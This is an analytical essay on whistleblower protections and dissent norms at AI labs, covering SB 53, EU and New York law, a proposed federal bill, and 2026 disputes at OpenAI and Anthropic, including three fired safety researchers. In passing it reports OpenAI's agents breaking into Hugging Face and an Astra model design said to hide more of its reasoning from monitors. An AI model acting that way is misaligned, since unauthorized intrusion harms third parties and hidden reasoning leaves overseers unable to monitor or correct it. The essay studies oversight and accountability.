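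The Senate negotiations led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar could matter more. Stan (2026) describes the draft bill in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe models. If it passed, some reckless risks would become illegal, and employees could report them as violations. But the draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including SB 53's whistleblower protections. The senators had not published the text by mid-September. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that three other AI bills had no timetable for a vote either.

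### Three reports under five sets of rules

The table below assumes that the employee belongs to a group the law protects, has reasonable grounds and reports to a recipient the law allows.

| | A leader misled the board | The company broke its own safety framework | A leader took a lawful but reckless risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only if the lie also broke the act or hid a catastrophic danger | Yes, for the framework the act requires | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
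| EU directive and AI Act | Only if the lie also breached EU law | Probably, if the company uses the framework to comply with the AI Act | Not if truly lawful, but the AI Act makes some such risks illegal |
| New York's labor law and RAISE Act | Only if the lie also broke a law or hid a public danger | Probably, from January 2027 | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |
| Securities rule | Only if it may also have misled investors | Only if the company may have misled investors about it | No, unless the company may have misled investors about it |
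| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Only if it also broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed | Not by itself | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |

The law gives the least protection to an employee who reports that a leader misled the board. Deceiving directors can breach an executive's fiduciary duty, but the executive owes that duty to the company, and its directors or shareholders normally enforce it. SB 53 does ban materially false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. It is doubtful whether a chief executive's private remark to the directors counts as a statement by the developer, whereas a false claim in a published safety report much more clearly does.

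A company's framework could change this answer. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows it. If a lab promised in its framework to give its directors complete and accurate test results, hiding a failed test from them would violate the framework and therefore the law. Any employee in California could then report it as a violation.

It is also unclear whether SB 53 protects an employee who goes straight to the overseers. It covers reports to a person with authority over the employee, or to another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. A company director might count as the first. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are less likely to, because they choose directors but do not manage staff. The federal bill has a similar gap, since it covers reports to a supervisor or someone else "working for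 the employer".

### Trade secrets and the press

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. A report about a model's ability to help build a weapon could help someone build one, and details of a lab's security could help a thief. SB 53 therefore exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing those reports with other agencies. But security can also be a reason to report a problem. Under Grassley's bill, an employee could report security so weak that a foreign government might steal the technology.

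A federal law from 2016 also protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It may not protect an employee who reveals a trade secret to warn an official about a danger that breaks no law, even where another law forbids the company to retaliate.

Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill protects employees who disclose information to journalists or outside researchers. Neither protects an employee who confides in an evaluator from METR or Apollo Research working inside the lab, unless the company has authorized the conversation. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill may also not protect evaluators who report a lab, because they work for another organization and often have no paid contract with the lab.

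The EU directive protects some public disclosures. An employee can go public if an earlier report to the authorities brought no appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. They can also go public if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or is unlikely to work. Gitau and colleagues want similar conditions in the American bill, with an exception for classified information. They call direct public disclosure unprecedented in the US, which is slightly too strong. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about a plan to cut security on flights. But he was a government employee, and private-sector workers rarely have that protection.

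Allowing disclosure to the press is risky, because an employee may misjudge what is safe to publish and publication can't be undone. Excluding the press entirely also has a drawback, since journalists exposed the problems at Save the Children, Oxfam and the NRA before the formal inquiries or lawsuit began. The European conditions are a reasonable compromise, because they give the authorities the first chance to act in most cases.

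For now, going public can cost employees a lot of money. In 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A proposal before the New York City Council would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies pay, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). If the largest fine were $1 million, as under SB 53, even a 30% share would be only $300,000.

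In September 2026, after four months at Anthropic, Jacob Coxon gave up his equity and left to warn that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that several current employees publicly agreed with him. None of the American laws in the table clearly protects an employee who says this in public, so those who stayed were relying largely on Anthropic's tolerance.

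## How can people who share a mission keep disagreeing with its leaders?

Many warnings about AI have no legal protection, so an employee who disagrees with a lab's leaders often has to rely on the lab's dissent norms. These are the shared rules, written or not, about who may disagree with leaders, how, and with what consequences. Psychologists have tested one popular norm, appointing a critic, and the US State Department has run a formal dissent channel since 1971. OpenAI's staff have challenged its leaders repeatedly since 2024, and in October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that remains unresolved.

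### Leaving or speaking up

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organization gets worse, its members can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it, which he called voice. Exit can remove the people who would have complained. Hirschman's first example was the Nigerian railway, which served its customers badly. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks, so the railway lost its most demanding critics and did not improve.

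A lab's safety staff could lose its objectors in the same way. Suppose 6 of 30 researchers think a launch is reckless, and 3 of those 6 resign over it. The share of objectors falls from 20% to 11%, and the 3 who remain are more isolated the next time they object.

Hirschman argued that loyalty makes people slower to leave and so gives them more reason to speak up, and Packer later made a similar argument. But Hirschman thought they also need a credible threat to leave, because leaders can more easily ignore people who have nowhere to go. OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 fits this well. Microsoft's job offer made it easy for staff to leave, and their demand for Altman's return became very hard to refuse.

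Hirschman also saw that some people can't fully leave an organization, because its output still affects them. A researcher who quits an AI lab still lives with the effects of its models. Such people have a reason to stay longer, and to fight the organization from outside if they do leave.

Staying to object can also be futile. Hirschman drew on the account of James Thomson, a former White House aide who had watched officials with doubts about the Vietnam War become the government's accepted in-house critics. Their colleagues knew what they would say and discounted it, while the doubters could feel they had done their duty.

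### Sincere and assigned dissenters

Organizations sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, someone asked to argue against a plan, to get the benefits of disagreement without the friction. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Small groups discussed a case on which one member disagreed with the rest. In some groups that member seemed sincere, and in others everyone knew that the experimenters had assigned the role. Sincere dissent led the other participants to consider more sides of the case, while the devil's advocate tended to make them think of further arguments for the view they already held.

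A second experiment, *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants did not know what the first kind believed, but they knew that the second disagreed with the assigned argument and that the third agreed with it. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than any of the advocates. The result for the third kind is the most surprising, since that advocate also believed the argument. Listeners may give less weight to someone who takes no risk by disagreeing and whom they can't hope to persuade.

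Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found something similar among managers and other employees deciding on an investment. Real disagreement among group members did more than a devil's advocate to stop them from looking mainly for information that supported their first choice. A devil's advocate may still be better than nothing. In a 1986 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, groups of business students that used one made better recommendations than groups that aimed for consensus, although the consensus groups were happier with the experience.

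These experiments involved short discussions in which the dissenter had no job to lose. They show that sincere disagreement can improve other people's thinking, but not that a chief executive will tolerate it for years. They also suggest that a lab can't replace its real critics with people appointed to disagree.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

In 1970, State Department employees signed a letter protesting the American invasion of Cambodia, and President Nixon wanted them fired. The department set up its Dissent Channel the following year. An employee who disagrees with a foreign policy can write to the Policy Planning Staff, which passes the message to the secretary of state and other senior officials. The department's rules call for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days, and forbid reprisals. The channel excludes complaints about management and personnel,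 so a diplomat could not use it to report that the secretary of state was dishonest.

The best-known messages had little visible effect on policy. In April 1971, American officials in Dhaka sent a message condemning their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon went on supporting Pakistan, and his administration soon recalled the consul general, Archer Blood, who had endorsed the message. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama did not order them. About 1,000 employees objected to President Trump's travel ban in 2017. Despite the rule against reprisals, the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

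Outsiders are probably too pessimistic about the channel. Messages are confidential, so the public tends to hear about the ones that leaked. People would have little reason to leak a message that persuaded an official.

Unlike a conversation, the channel leaves a written record that can also show what leaders knew and when. On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left. It fell on 15 August. Members of a House committee eventually read the message after a subpoena, and could compare the warning with what the department had done.

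### The price of criticizing OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI made it very expensive for employees to leave and then criticize the company. The news site Vox revealed that departing employees had 60 days to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage OpenAI, or they risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. The agreement forbade them to mention that it existed. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the events where they could sell their equity.

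OpenAI replied that it had never canceled anyone's vested equity and would not. Altman apologized and said he hadn't known about the provision, though Vox then published company documents with such terms and his signature. OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

In Hirschman's terms, the agreements weakened voice as well as exit. A researcher who threatens to resign and explain why has some influence, but much less if everyone knows that explaining would cost the researcher a great deal of money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, told Fortune (2024) that people who stayed were under pressure too. He described a "chilling effect" on employees trying to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was fit to publish.

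In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies to accept four principles. The first was to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop punishing such criticism by withholding money people had earned. The second was to give people an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a qualified independent body. The third was to support a culture in which staff could criticize the company publicly as long as they didn't reveal trade secrets. The fourth and most contentious was not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI were all anonymous.

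OpenAI had fired another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, that April over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). He had also sent directors a memo criticizing the company's security, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. No outsider with access to the evidence has published a finding on who was right.

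Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the letter as part of a pattern familiar from Meta and Google. A company prioritizes a team working on the harms of its products, then executives lose interest and the team loses resources. Some idealistic team members speak out, and the company eliminates the team in a reorganization. OpenAI had dissolved its team on controlling superhuman AI a few weeks before the letter. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had just resigned, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

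### A petition and two resignations

Two years later, dissent was far more open. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* notes that 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI.

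The breach had made the danger much easier to believe in, and anyone who signed the petition did so alongside many others. The petition was also easier to sign than an accusation, because it asked for a slowdown across the industry and an employee could support that without claiming that their own chief executive was dishonest or reckless. Leaders could agree with it too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman backed the plan.

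That agreement is better for dissenters than hostility, and it may have contributed to the delays that both companies later accepted. But when leaders adopt their critics' language, the remaining disagreements are about particular decisions, such as whether to run a test this week, and employees can't settle those with an open letter.

Jacob Coxon chose exit, resigning from Anthropic in September. Although a rival's models had caused the breach at Hugging Face, it contributed to his decision, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). His case is close to the one Hirschman described, in which a member can't escape a danger by leaving but leaves to fight it from outside. Coxon quickly got the attention of lawmakers, which few researchers inside a lab can do. But he had worked at Anthropic only a short time, which made it easier for skeptics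 to doubt how much he knew about its leaders.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and resigned around the start of October, was harder to dismiss on those grounds. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his essay in The Atlantic, where he called his former colleagues smart and well-meaning but wrote that OpenAI "is failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its testing systems and improving its monitoring of models. That week it also shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests.

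Under OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement, Robinson could have lost his equity for writing that essay. His freedom to publish it is an improvement, but OpenAI also lost a safety employee who thought the company was moving too fast.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. He was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the Hugging Face breach. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and had coined the term "pacing". Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, worked on the breach investigation, and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.

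OpenAI reportedly began its inquiry after The Information published an article on 1 September about Astra, whose design was said to improve performance while hiding more of its reasoning. OpenAI suspected a leak. Free Press Journal, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the security team called the three into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their Signal chats. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and found that some of the messages had been set to disappear.

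OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and later that a "thorough investigation" had found breaches of clear policies. It told NPR that they had violated policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the specific violations.

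The researchers answered on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two internal advisory groups. They denied being the source for The Information's article, which they said had damaged their efforts to limit hard-to-monitor designs. They did not believe their dealings with outsiders had ever gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. They wrote that policies for the breach investigation "were being developed in real time" and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They said Balesni had consulted his managers, coordinated with directors and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

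The accusation against Wang was different. She said OpenAI had told her the reason was her access to an executive's email. In the letter, the researchers explained that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department had failed to. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

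They also complained about how the company had treated them. Korbak said a manager told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organizations. The three had heard a rumor that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but they said nobody had raised the accusation with them.

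Based on public information, parts of OpenAI's case are plausible. Disappearing messages prevent a company from checking what an employee shared. Balesni also confirms that he gave outsiders edited documents, and he may have misjudged which details were sensitive. OpenAI had particular reason to worry about secrets, because weeks earlier police had arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging a meeting room. Publishing the details might expose the same secrets again or harm the people involved.

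But OpenAI had let researchers from both METR and Redwood examine internal records about the breach, so contact with those organizations was not in itself improper. If Korbak's account is right, he also lost his job without learning which message had broken which rule, which made the accusation almost impossible to answer. Koch, who supports AI whistleblowers, argues that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own conduct.

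Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. There seems to be no public reply, and no court, regulator or independent investigator appears to have published a finding. The researchers may have broken a clear rule, followed a vague one in good faith, or lost their jobs because they were inconvenient. The public evidence doesn't show which, and the answer could differ for each of them.

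In any of these cases, the dismissals may have silenced other people. Employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid doing it, so the safest choice is to talk less. A research leader told staff in a memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations, which were to keep working with outside evaluators, to keep models' reasoning monitorable, and to support open discussion between safety researchers inside and outside the company. In November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors, so the three were wrong to fear that it might end that relationship, though it granted less access than Altman had promised.

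### What employees told a reporter

Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report published on 24 November. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were.

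OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". To improve security, Anthropic had already delayed the first stage of training for one model.

The report doesn't count how many employees hold each view, and people who talk to reporters may be unusually worried. But it does describe staff at both companies arguing about whether to train the next model at all. Their main complaint was that the argument might not affect what executives did.

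An earlier episode at OpenAI makes that complaint easier to believe. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. When one of the same lawmakers asked OpenAI about the breach in August, the company did not mention the warnings.

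### Which norms hold up

No experiment has compared AI labs with different rules for dissent, so the evidence for any rule comes from cases like these and from research in other settings. The evidence is strongest for letting people leave and criticize the lab. OpenAI's exit agreements put the largest penalty on departing employees who could have told the public the most, and the company has kept operating without those agreements. A lab can still protect its trade secrets with an ordinary confidentiality agreement.

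Written rules on outside contacts would have helped both sides in the October dispute. They could list which organizations an employee may talk to, on which subjects and through which apps, and name the person who decides whether a document is safe to share. If OpenAI had banned disappearing messages in advance, it could have cited the ban without revealing anything confidential. If it had approved them for work with evaluators, it could hardly have held their use against Korbak. Clear rules also matter because American whistleblower laws give little protection to someone who confides in an evaluator without the company's permission. But lawyers might write the rules so tightly that employees stop talking to evaluators.

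Recorded objections that reach the board would address a different failure. The two employees who warned about monitoring were heard, but apparently by executives who wanted the tests to go quickly. Nothing public shows that the Safety and Security Committee learned of the warning. A written objection, sent to the committee with the employee's consent, would have let its members ask which tests had no monitoring. Directors can't read every technical disagreement, so the employee should have to say that ordinary discussion has failed, as the State Department expects of its dissenters. Company lawyers may also resist, because a written warning could be strong evidence in a lawsuit against the company, but its value as evidence also makes it useful to the board.

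The case for a duty to reply is weaker. The State Department has had one for decades, with little visible influence on policy, and OpenAI's executives did reply to the warning about monitoring. The person whose decision is in dispute can reply by repeating the decision. The duty is more useful if that person must answer the objection in writing and the directors see both documents. An executive who writes that a launch date matters more than monitoring then has to defend that choice to the board.

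Sincere dissenters also need some protection from dismissal, since Nemeth's experiments suggest that appointed critics are a poor substitute for them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that outsiders currently learn only what a lab chooses to tell them about its safety incidents. The lab also decides alone whether an employee who talked about an incident deserved to be fired. A reviewer outside management, whom the executives can neither choose nor remove, could read the relevant messages in confidence, hear both sides, and report whether the employee broke a rule that existed at the time and whether others who broke it kept their jobs. The reviewer could publish those findings without revealing a model's design.

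Such reviews could be abused. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work might raise a safety concern first to get a review. A company that suspects a leak also can't leave the suspect with access to its secrets for months. It could suspend the person on full pay during the review and give the reviewer a deadline of a few weeks. An employee with a weak case would then delay the dismissal only slightly. In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni did not ask for a review of their own dismissals or for their jobs back. They ended it with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan that staff had used in November 2023 to demand Altman's return.
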